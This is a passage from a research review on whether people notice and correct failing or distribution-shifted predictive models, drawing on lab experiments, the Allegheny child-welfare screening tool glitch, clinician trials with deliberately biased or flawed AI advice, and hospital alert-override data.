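| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Participants' answers matched the model's about ten percentage points less often when the defendant was young, probably because people and models drew different conclusions about young defendants rather than because participants distrusted the model. In each task, one group of 216 participants never saw the model's predictions, and their answers also matched the model's less often for young defendants. In the reoffending task, the drop in agreement was statistically significant in this group but not in two of the three groups that saw a prediction with every case.

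When the model wrongly predicted whether a young defendant would break the release terms, participants who saw its prediction were more likely to give the same wrong answer than those who worked without the model.

Interviews with 15 people in a pilot study suggest that participants tended to reject a model's prediction when the explanation shown with it contradicted their intuitions. For example, one participant thought a drug offence was too minor to make someone break the terms of release. That reason for doubting the model's reasoning applies to defendants of any age.

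For biographies, participants' answers matched the model's more often on the short, unfamiliar texts, but by less than four percentage points. Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt less sure of themselves with so little to read and turned to the model. The same could have happened in Chiang and Yin's experiment, since a case that is unfamiliar to a model is often hard for a person too. But people working without the model did better on short biographies than on long ones, so some of the extra agreement may come from participants being right more often.

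Some participants could change a defendant's details, such as age, and see how the prediction changed. They found the model's help more useful than did participants who saw a fixed explanation, but they were no less likely to agree with the model when it was wrong.

### Judging a model by how often it agrees

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people aren't told how accurate a model is, they judge it by how often it agrees with them. In the first of three experiments, 301 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were right.

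Lu and Yin randomly gave each participant one of three models. The first 20 predictions were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about, although most of those people had been wrong on six. All three models were right on 14 of the 20, but one agreed with the pilot majority on 40% of them, one on 70% and one on 100%. All participants then got the same advice on ten harder predictions. When their first answer differed from the model's, participants with the 100% model switched to its answer more often than those with the 40% model, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more even when it was wrong.

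The model whose answers most closely matched the participants' made the same six mistakes as most people. The model whose answers matched least got all six right and made its mistakes elsewhere. Participants could have learned more from the second model, but they trusted it less.

Judging by agreement is not foolish in itself. Suppose a person is right with probability h and a model with probability m on yes-or-no questions, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

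agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m)

If a person is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, they agree on 74% of cases. If a shift reduces the model's accuracy to 60% and leaves the person's unchanged, agreement falls to 58%, a drop that someone keeping count could notice.

The rule fails if the shift misleads the person and the model in the same way, as the change in troponin tests could. It can also make a good model look bad. If a hospital retrains its model on the new test but the doctor doesn't change her habits, the doctor and the model will disagree more often because the model has improved.

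Covariate shift causes a different problem, because people feel surest about familiar cases. If a model is right on 90% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and unfamiliar cases grow from none to 20 in every 100, its errors rise from 10 to 18. But someone who judges the model only on the 80 familiar cases, where she feels sure of her own answer, will find that it agrees with her as often as before. She may then follow its advice on the other 20. Lu and Yin warn that people can overgeneralise in this way when a model's accuracy varies between types of case.

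In the second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 predictions that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, the accuracy figure affected how much they relied on the model, and earlier agreement had no clear effect. The figure helps if it is still correct, but *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out that AI systems are commonly used on data from unknown distributions. A reassuring figure from before a shift might lead people to discount disagreements that would otherwise make them suspicious.

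The third experiment, with 402 people, varied how sure participants felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreeing with the model on predictions they felt sure about made them rely on it less, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the predictions they agreed on. If they had been unsure about most of those, confident disagreement made no difference. Lu and Yin fear that people who feel they lack expertise may not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts something they do know. A distribution shift could put even an experienced professional in that position.

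This last result is less secure than the other two because Lu and Yin left out 94 people who had agreed with the model too often. They did this to make the groups comparable, but dropping participants based on their behavior during an experiment can undo the benefit of random assignment.

### One correction for every case

If a model predicts a number, such as how many days a patient will stay in hospital, a person can adjust the prediction. People should usually adjust more on unfamiliar cases, where the model's errors tend to be larger. In three experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people do this (*Warnings and Endorsements*). They expected "naïve adjusting behavior", in which people adjust predictions by amounts that are too similar for familiar and unfamiliar cases.

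In the first experiment in *Warnings and Endorsements*, some participants saw only familiar cases, some saw only unfamiliar ones, and others saw a mixture. Participants who saw a mixture made final predictions that were 143% to 176% farther from the best possible ones than participants who saw only one kind of case.

This could happen with a hypothetical model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital after an operation. Its predictions are two days too short for patients of the ages it was trained on, and ten days too short for much older patients. A doctor who sees only the younger group can learn to add about two days, and a doctor who sees only the older group can learn to add about ten. A third doctor sees equal numbers of both and adds six days for everyone, so her predictions are four days too long for the younger patients and four days too short for the older ones. If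 the first two doctors' adjustments are typically off by 1.6 days, her four-day error is 150% larger, which is within the range the experiment found.

The example also suggests that the harm can be hard to see when unfamiliar cases are rare. If only one patient in 20 is very old, a doctor who applies the average correction to everyone will add 2.4 days to every prediction. Her predictions will be only 0.4 days off for most patients, so her method will seem to work, but they will be 7.6 days too short for the very old.

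People therefore seem able to correct for a model's weakness when it is the same in every case. A shift may be harder for them to handle when it brings a few unfamiliar patients into an ordinary ward than when it affects every patient at once.

### Warnings about unusual inputs

A program can compare a case's inputs with the training data and flag the case for the user if they are unusual. In the second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases reduced participants' average distance from the best prediction by 35%. An endorsement, which was a message that the case was familiar, reduced it by 28%. Using both reduced it by 49%.

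It is odd that endorsements added anything to warnings, because if every unfamiliar case carries a warning, a case without one must be familiar. Participants apparently did not draw that conclusion, or did not act on it. Hospital staff likewise often failed to notice when a reminder had stopped appearing.

Even with both messages, people probably did worse than they would have with only one kind of case. Mixing the two kinds made their distance from the best prediction 2.43 to 2.76 times as large, and a 49% reduction would leave it 1.24 to 1.41 times as large. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two experiments. In a third experiment, the messages still worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data, and real shifts often begin with such cases.

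Such messages work best for covariate shift. Under concept shift, the inputs can look ordinary. The program would then endorse a wrong prediction, and a user who had learned to trust its endorsements would adjust that prediction less than she should.

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) also found that people respond to this kind of information. They turned a measure of how unusual each input was into a confidence score. When making a medical decision, participants trusted results with a high score and disregarded results with a low one. The paper also showed how badly medical models can perform on unfamiliar inputs. A model for skin lesions was right on 92% of its own test images but 74% of images from another collection, and it diagnosed every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion.

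Showing users a model's confidence can do harm if that confidence doesn't account for unfamiliar inputs. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, explain that a conventional image classifier reports high confidence even for objects it was never trained to recognise. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The experiment did not involve distribution shift, but it suggests that people could give an overconfident model the least scrutiny on the cases that most need it.

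But a warning doesn't guarantee that people will correct the error. Harris and colleagues asked 130 people to check a model that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. They told everyone that it could not classify other animals. In each round, participants had 18 seconds to look at 15 pictures, and a yellow border marked the five that the model had got wrong. These five were cats and dogs for half of the participants and other small mammals, such as squirrels, for the rest.

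The researchers expected people to do better with the other mammals, where the reason for the error was obvious. Those participants responded faster and felt they understood the model better, but they corrected fewer errors and were no less willing to rely on the model. The experiment shows that the warnings helped less than expected with unfamiliar animals, but it can't show whether they helped at all, because both groups saw the same borders.

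### How far the results carry over to professionals

Lu and Yin caution against applying their findings to experts making serious decisions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their participants do not represent judges. Experts generally take less advice than laypeople, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm. A doctor might therefore follow a failing model less often than an online worker would, but she might also ignore a good one.

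A clinician's confidence is probably better founded too, which would make her agreement with the model a more useful guide. But she and the model have learned from similar patients, so they are more likely to share mistakes. She could use her medical knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar patient, but she could not use it to work out which patients were in the training data or how large an adjustment to make. Trials with clinicians give more direct evidence on whether they reject wrong advice.

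These experiments are also better evidence about how people correct individual cases than about whether they detect a shift. Liu and colleagues gave each participant ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases, so participants never saw a working model begin to fail. Even if they had, twenty cases would rarely be enough to establish that its accuracy had changed.

Lai and colleagues came closer to testing detection, because they asked people to judge a model on whole groups of cases. They recruited 240 online workers to write rules about when to trust a model that identified abusive comments. A rule might say, for example, to trust the model on comments containing a particular insult. Some participants worked with a model trained on comments from the same online community, and others with one trained on different data.

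The rules made both models' flags more precise, meaning that a larger share of the flagged comments were abusive. But with the model trained on different data, flagging every comment that contained a chosen keyword worked better than combining the keywords with the model. The participants would have done better to drop that model, but their task was to find where it worked, not to decide whether to use it.

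Lai and colleagues also ran a version of their model on a real discussion forum on Reddit, where it sent the moderators reports of comments it classified as abusive. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because too many of the reports were false. They knew their community well and, like the nurses at Michigan, had to deal with every report themselves. The paper mentions this only briefly and gives no earlier accuracy for comparison, so the model may never have worked on that forum.

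## Do trained professionals correct a model that gives wrong answers?

The best evidence that professionals can correct a faulty model comes from a child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports the county should investigate. Unlike the online participants who judged defendants and biographies, they are trained staff making decisions about real children. Since August 2016, a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. In the tool's early years, a technical glitch caused errors in its inputs, which made some scores wrong.

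In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the glitch to test whether workers followed wrong scores. They studied 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those the county must investigate by law. One of the tool's two models predicts whether the county will later remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. Workers see only the higher of the two scores, or the highest score for any child if the report concerns several. If a removal score reaches 18, the tool flags the case for "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it.

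The glitch was that the database queries supplying the tool's inputs sometimes returned zero when the true figure was higher. The model could therefore score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. The researchers reran the model on the correct inputs and compared each new score with the one the worker had seen. Most scores were the same or close.

This affected the model much like concept shift. The model was trained on real counts, and some of the families with a zero now had a troubled history, so a zero implied more risk than it had in training. But the families had not changed, and workers could still look up their true history.

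Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the others. If they had just followed the score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was right. Workers also investigated families who should have had a mandatory flag as often as those who had one, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

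The investigations suggest that these decisions were good. Of the investigated families with scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and for 15% of the others. A different social worker decides whether to open a case, and according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the score is not shared beyond call screening.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of families whose mandatory flag was wrong, somewhat less than the 66% for all families with a mandatory flag but more than the roughly 45% for all reports. Some wrongly flagged families may have been just below the cut-off, so their real risk may explain part of the gap between 57% and 45%.

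In a longer version of the study, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared families with the same correct scores. A wrong flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. When workers investigated a wrongly flagged family, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about three-quarters lower. The researchers describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

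Fogliato and colleagues also cite a 2012 study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. For violent offences, the judges gave lighter sentences when a recommendation was mistakenly low but tended to discount mistakenly high ones. The hotline workers, by contrast, resisted mistakenly low scores better than mistakenly high ones. Perhaps professionals resist a wrong recommendation mainly when following it would lead to the mistake they most want to avoid, which for a hotline worker is leaving a child in danger.

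### What helped the workers

De-Arteaga and colleagues discussed the results with county staff and suggested two main reasons. Workers could still hear the original report and open the family's records, where the history was correct even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score.

The study did not vary either condition, so both explanations are plausible but untested. There is also some reason to doubt how much workers used the records. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, report that before the tool arrived, the county gave workers little guidance on using the data and could not check whether they had looked at it. In conversations with the researchers, workers and supervisors said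 they focused mainly on the child's age and the allegation. The call itself may therefore have helped more than the database. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool for the county.)

Experienced staff did not always make good decisions without the tool either. Allegheny County says that under the old system, staff declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If the county used the model to measure risk, these figures may overstate the staff's errors, because workers might have had good reasons based on information the model did not have.

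The glitch also did not affect families at random, because a false zero can change a score only if the family has something in its record. Such families may worry a hotline worker for reasons that the score never captured. In Fogliato and colleagues' figures, among families with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. If workers had only been correcting for the error, the odds should have been about equal. So the affected families were probably more worrying in other ways, which may partly explain the gap between 60% and 30%.

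### Who found the glitch

The results do not show that workers noticed which scores were wrong. A worker who heard an alarming report, read the family's history and decided to investigate might have paid little attention to a score of 12, and so corrected the error without noticing it. Workers did not ignore the tool altogether, since they investigated 58% of the highest-risk families before they had it and 71% afterwards.

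Fogliato and colleagues write that "the county discovered" the glitch some time after introducing the tool. They do not explain how, and do not credit the hotline workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they had not. The county confirmed in the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that the tool had sometimes shown wrong scores for more than two years. Workers may have complained during that time without any public record of it, but no complaint led to a quick repair.

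*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites an interview study in which workers considered the tool unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly. The county had told them little about how it worked, and they made a game of guessing. Such general suspicion is closer to detecting a fault than rejecting a single score is, but it does not identify the fault. A surprising score could have come from a false zero or from an ordinary feature of the model, and the workers had no way to tell which.

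Rittenhouse and colleagues explain that workers also did not learn what happened to a family after making their recommendation, except in some very rare cases in which a child died or nearly died, so a worker who was right to distrust a score would not normally find out.

The fault also would not have stood out in the number of overrides. Associated Press reports that workers disagreed with about a third of the tool's scores, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the glitch affected only a small fraction of reports. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all flagged families and 43% of those whose flag was wrong. If one flag in ten was wrong, the glitch would have raised the overall share only from 33% to 34%.

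Rerunning the model on corrected inputs shows which scores were wrong. In April 2022, county staff sent a file of such scores to another group of researchers, who describe it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022). A hotline worker could not rerun the model this way during a call.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Hospitals also count on doctors to catch a model's mistakes, but the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that the assumption that people will review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true". A trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 supports the warning.

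The trial involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, the physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (lasting lung damage, often from smoking) was responsible. They assessed two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over.

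Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heatmap that coloured the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The table shows how often the clinicians were right. Without any help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Without heatmaps, the accurate model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models' predictions lowered it by 11.3. Clinicians would therefore do worse with a model than without one if it gave predictions like the biased ones for more than about one patient in five. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three.

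Clinicians who saw heatmaps with the biased predictions were right about 2.3 percentage points more often than those who did not, a difference small enough to be chance. The true benefit of the heatmaps could have been as large as 7.2 points, but even that would have left the clinicians about four points below their unaided accuracy. A heatmap could have revealed the bias by, for example, highlighting areas of low bone density in a patient over 80, which is a sign of age and not of pneumonia. But heatmaps also came with a gain of 1.5 points when the model was accurate, so there is little sign that they exposed the bias in particular.

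Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. If a heatmap highlights bone, the clinician has to realise that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and that age is a poor reason to predict pneumonia. The clinician must then make a separate diagnosis, because the heatmap does not show whether this patient has pneumonia, and many 80-year-olds with respiratory failure do.

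Heatmaps, which show the parts of a scan that influenced a model, may add little even when the model is working. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the model, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

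Displaying a model's inputs is a different kind of explanation and could work better for some faults. If a screen had listed "earlier reports: 0" for a family with six on record, a hotline worker could have seen the mistake without understanding the model. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a neat summary might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. They would then have been more likely to overlook children whose risk the tool had understated. Displaying the inputs would not have helped much against the biased models, because the patient's age was correct but the models used it wrongly.

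### Doctors with flawed chatbot advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of whether errors in AI advice mislead doctors who have been trained in the weaknesses of AI. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

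Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given sound advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time with flawed advice and 90.5% with sound advice.

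The average understates the harm the errors did where they occurred. If the whole loss came from the three patients with flawed advice, scores on those patients fell by about 28 points. Reading the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group read it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

Wrong information from any source might have lowered the doctors' scores. If so, "automation bias" is the wrong name for what happened. To settle the question, researchers would have to give some doctors the same errors but attribute them to a colleague or a textbook.

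The objection is fair, but it has little bearing on whether doctors are a good safeguard. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a model's mistakes needs them to reject wrong advice. These doctors often failed to do so, whether because the advice came from a machine or because it sounded plausible.

A bigger weakness for this purpose is that every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT's advice. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore be help that the flawed-advice group missed rather than harm. The *JAMA* trial also measured clinicians without a model, which makes it possible to separate the two. Without heatmaps, its gap between accurate and biased predictions was 14.2 points, of which 2.9 were lost help and 11.3 were harm. The two trials scored answers differently, so the split may differ, but it would be surprising if the chatbot's errors had done no harm.

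### What planted errors can show about a shift

Unlike in the Allegheny study, the researchers in these trials chose which advice would be wrong, so they knew the right answer for every patient and can be confident that the errors caused the drop in accuracy. The trials are therefore good evidence that wrong output can lead clinicians to make wrong decisions.

The *JAMA* trial also resembles a real shift in that its errors followed a pattern. A model that is wrong about everyone over 80 is more like a model used on an unfamiliar population than like a chatbot that makes unrelated mistakes in three answers. But each clinician saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three sound ones, and so had little chance to work out what the faulty ones had in common, even if one seemed odd. Neither trial measured whether participants concluded that the model was unreliable as a whole, so neither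 shows how well clinicians detect a shift.

In other ways the trials could make clinicians look worse than they are. The patients existed only on paper, so a doctor could not examine them again, order another test or wait to see how they responded to treatment. The doctor also had no earlier performance to compare the model's with, as is true of staff at a hospital that has just installed one. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue more generally that current evaluations of clinical AI often fail to capture when it is and isn't useful to clinicians. They want researchers to look beyond measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task.

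Errors were easier to catch in the trials than in many real shifts, because the participants' medical knowledge, such as how pneumonia looks, was still correct and only the advice was wrong. A new disease or laboratory test can mislead the doctor as well as the model. The planted errors were also serious enough to change a diagnosis, whereas a real shift may move each risk estimate by only a few points.

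### Why the hotline workers did better

The hotline results differ from the trial results partly because the researchers measured success differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers treated families with the same displayed score differently when the score was wrong. Workers could pass that test just by using other information. The trials measured whether wrong advice made people less accurate, which is a stricter test. Fogliato and colleagues made the closest equivalent comparison for the hotline, between families with the same correct score, and found mixed results. Understated scores did not stop workers from investigating, but wrong flags apparently led to unnecessary investigations.

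The two explanations from Allegheny, access to the original information and earlier experience, do not account for the rest of the difference by themselves. Clinicians in the *JAMA* trial also had the original information, including the X-ray. Most had probably learned to diagnose respiratory failure without a model, and the doctors in Pakistan had also taken a course on AI. Both factors may be necessary for correcting a model, but they were not enough in either trial.

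A more important difference may be what the model predicted. The Allegheny score estimated the long-term risk that the county would remove a child or receive another report, while workers had to decide whether the current report needed an investigation. They also had to consider what the caller had said and whether the county had recently investigated the family, so they could set the score aside without deciding that it was wrong. A pneumonia model predicts the same thing the doctor is trying to diagnose. To reject its prediction, she has to believe that her own diagnosis is better, and the clinicians in the *JAMA* trial were wrong more than a quarter of the time without help.

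The Allegheny mistakes were also easier to check, because a hotline worker could confirm from the record whether a family had earlier reports. The worker was therefore a little like the person who knows about the professor's broken leg. The clinicians had no single fact to look up and had to weigh an X-ray and several uncertain signs against a confident prediction.

Two further differences favoured the hotline workers, although nobody has measured how much they mattered. Their errors could harm a real child, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who felt accountable to others were less prone to automation bias. Most of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong, so following one would often have done no damage.

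De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that research on automation bias has mostly involved diagnosis, including of faults in aircraft and machinery, where a person could in principle know the right answer. Studies of predictions about what people will do have more often found the opposite, that people reject a model after seeing it make mistakes. The trials involved diagnosis, while the hotline involved predicting behavior. On this view, lending staff might override a failing credit model more readily than doctors would override a failing diagnostic model, but the lending staff would probably also override a good one.

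The hotline's result may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who start after the tool's introduction will question it as readily as those who had done the job without it. The county has used the tool for more than ten years, and anyone who joined the hotline in that time has never screened its calls without a score.

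## Do ignored alerts hide a failing model or reveal it?

Hospital software usually records whether a clinician accepted or overrode an alert. These records cover millions of decisions, so they could in principle reveal a failing model. If more of its alerts are wrong, clinicians should override more of them. But clinicians already override most alerts, so a further rise may be hard to notice.

Most of the evidence concerns drug alerts, which follow fixed rules and warn a prescribing doctor about problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. Newer figures for other kinds of alert are also high. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify,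 and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode these about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the others.

A high override rate may mean that people are correctly rejecting poor alerts. The table gives results from one outpatient study in the review by Poly and colleagues. Reviewers in that study checked a sample of overrides against patients' records and published guidance.

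| Alert about | Alerts overridden | Overrides the reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|
| A drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| The patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| A combination of drugs | 60% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. You therefore can't tell from the override rate alone whether the alerts or the clinicians are at fault. Reviewers' standards may also differ. They approved none of the overrides of drug-combination alerts in one intensive care study and 82% in another. All five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

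Accepting an alert doesn't prove that it was useful either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviews 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant, so at least 154 of the 182 alerts that doctors did not override were irrelevant.

Fewer figures exist for alerts from risk models. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the low rate to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model.

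### Why clinicians stop responding

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention caused by many alerts of little value. One possible mechanism is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. Another is desensitisation, in which they respond less to a particular alert as they get used to it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and typically accepted about a fifth of them. Their likelihood of accepting a given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per appointment, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders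 that were repeats for the same patient within a year.

The number of appointments a clinician had in a year made no difference, but that is a crude measure of workload. It wouldn't show whether clinicians ignored more reminders on a busy afternoon.

Acceptance of new reminders did not decline over time, which counts against desensitisation. But the researchers could test only six new reminders, and they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Low acceptance may also be partly a cause of repeated reminders rather than a result, since a clinician who declines a reminder is likely to see it again.

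If overload is the main reason clinicians ignore alerts, a failing model that produces more false alarms will also make them less likely to act on its correct ones. Something similar happens with wearable devices that monitor hospital patients. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of the devices' alerts, and some staff came to ignore alarms that could have signalled real deterioration.

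Staff may not complain about poor alerts if they don't rely on them. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. If those alerts got worse, staff would have little reason to notice or complain.

### What a hospital can see that a clinician cannot

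Suppose a clinician receives 20 alerts a week and normally overrides 18 of them, or 90%. If the model gets worse and her override rate rises to 95%, she will override 19. She would have no reason to notice the change, because even at the old rate she would override 19 or 20 alerts in about 39% of weeks.

If 50 clinicians each receive 20 alerts a week, the hospital can pool 1,000 alerts. It would expect about 900 overrides at the old rate and 950 at the new one, and chance would rarely move either total by more than 20. This calculation treats overrides as more independent than they are, because the same patient can set off several alerts, but a rise of 50 would still be hard to miss if it continued for a few weeks.

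Such a small rise can reflect a large loss of accuracy. Let q be the share of alerts that are correct, a the share of correct alerts that clinicians accept, and b the share of wrong alerts that they accept. Then:

share of alerts accepted = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Suppose a quarter of alerts are correct, and clinicians accept 40% of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. They then accept 10% of all alerts and override 90%. If the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) halves to 12.5%, they accept 5%, so the override rate rises only to 95%.

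The formula also shows when counting overrides will fail to reveal a worsening model. If clinicians accept 10% of alerts whether they are right or wrong, a and b are equal, and the override rate will stay at 90% however bad the model becomes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit in this way. The New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of alerts about drug allergies and drug combinations, so their override rate was already above 99% and could hardly rise.

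Counting overrides can help an institution detect a failing model, as long as clinicians still respond differently to right and wrong alerts. A rise in overrides is a reason to investigate, although it may reflect a change in the clinicians rather than the model. Banks also track overrides of their models.

### How hospitals have used overrides

At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of three of the 11 most overridden alerts rose sharply during the six months. One of the three warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19, and grew to almost 10% of all overrides.

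The alert followed a fixed rule, but the hospital had changed around it, which resembles distribution shift. A panel of more than 30 experts did not recognise the alert. Interviews then revealed that nurses at the site with the most overrides considered infection surveillance outside their job. Many of these nurses were also new, and their patients were unusually complex. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended showing the alert only to infection control administrators.

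Staff judgment was more useful for explaining the surge than for detecting it. The override rate would not have singled out this alert, because it averaged 95.3% for the three alerts that had surged and 95.0% for the eight that had not. When staff override 95% of alerts, the number of overrides nearly equals the number of alerts, so Mayo could have found the surge by counting alerts alone.

Written comments can contribute more, because they may identify the error. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center review the comments clinicians type when they override alerts. The two health systems received 623,270 such comments between January 2019 and June 2022. One alert warned that a heart surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug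 that slows the heart. A clinician overrode it, writing that the patient "already received beta blocker". The reviewers found that the alert's list of beta blockers omitted a common one, carvedilol. When they added it, the number of these alerts fell by 97%.

Aaron and colleagues point out that comments can also expose a fault that has existed since an alert was introduced, which a change in the number of alerts cannot. This matters when a hospital adopts a tool designed for somewhere else. At a small community hospital in one of the two systems, a user complained about an alert prompting doctors to assign each patient to a primary team. The hospital had no such teams, so the alert had been wrong for every patient, and managers switched it off there.

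Clinicians constantly responded to a group of sepsis alerts by saying that the patients did not have sepsis. The team concluded that the main problem was a lack of explanation, so it rewrote the alerts to show the risk factors, vital signs and laboratory results behind them. Clinicians seemed to prefer the new version, but it appeared just as often. Rubins and colleagues do not report how many of the flagged patients had sepsis, so the clinicians may have been right. If they were, their feedback reached people who could change the alerts, but those people misdiagnosed the problem.

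These sepsis alerts followed fixed rules. Neither health system had yet set up an equivalent way to collect feedback on its predictive models.

### A sepsis model that clinicians answered

Clinicians responded much more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use at five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington area between April 2018 and March 2020. The model flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits. For 89% of the flagged patients, a doctor or other clinician qualified to treat them recorded whether they thought the patient had sepsis, and for 73% they did so within three hours.

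Clinicians confirmed only 38% of the TREWS alerts they answered. If dismissed and unanswered alerts both count as overrides, the override rate was 66%, well within the range for drug alerts. The more important difference from drug alerts is that TREWS collected an explicit yes or no for most patients.

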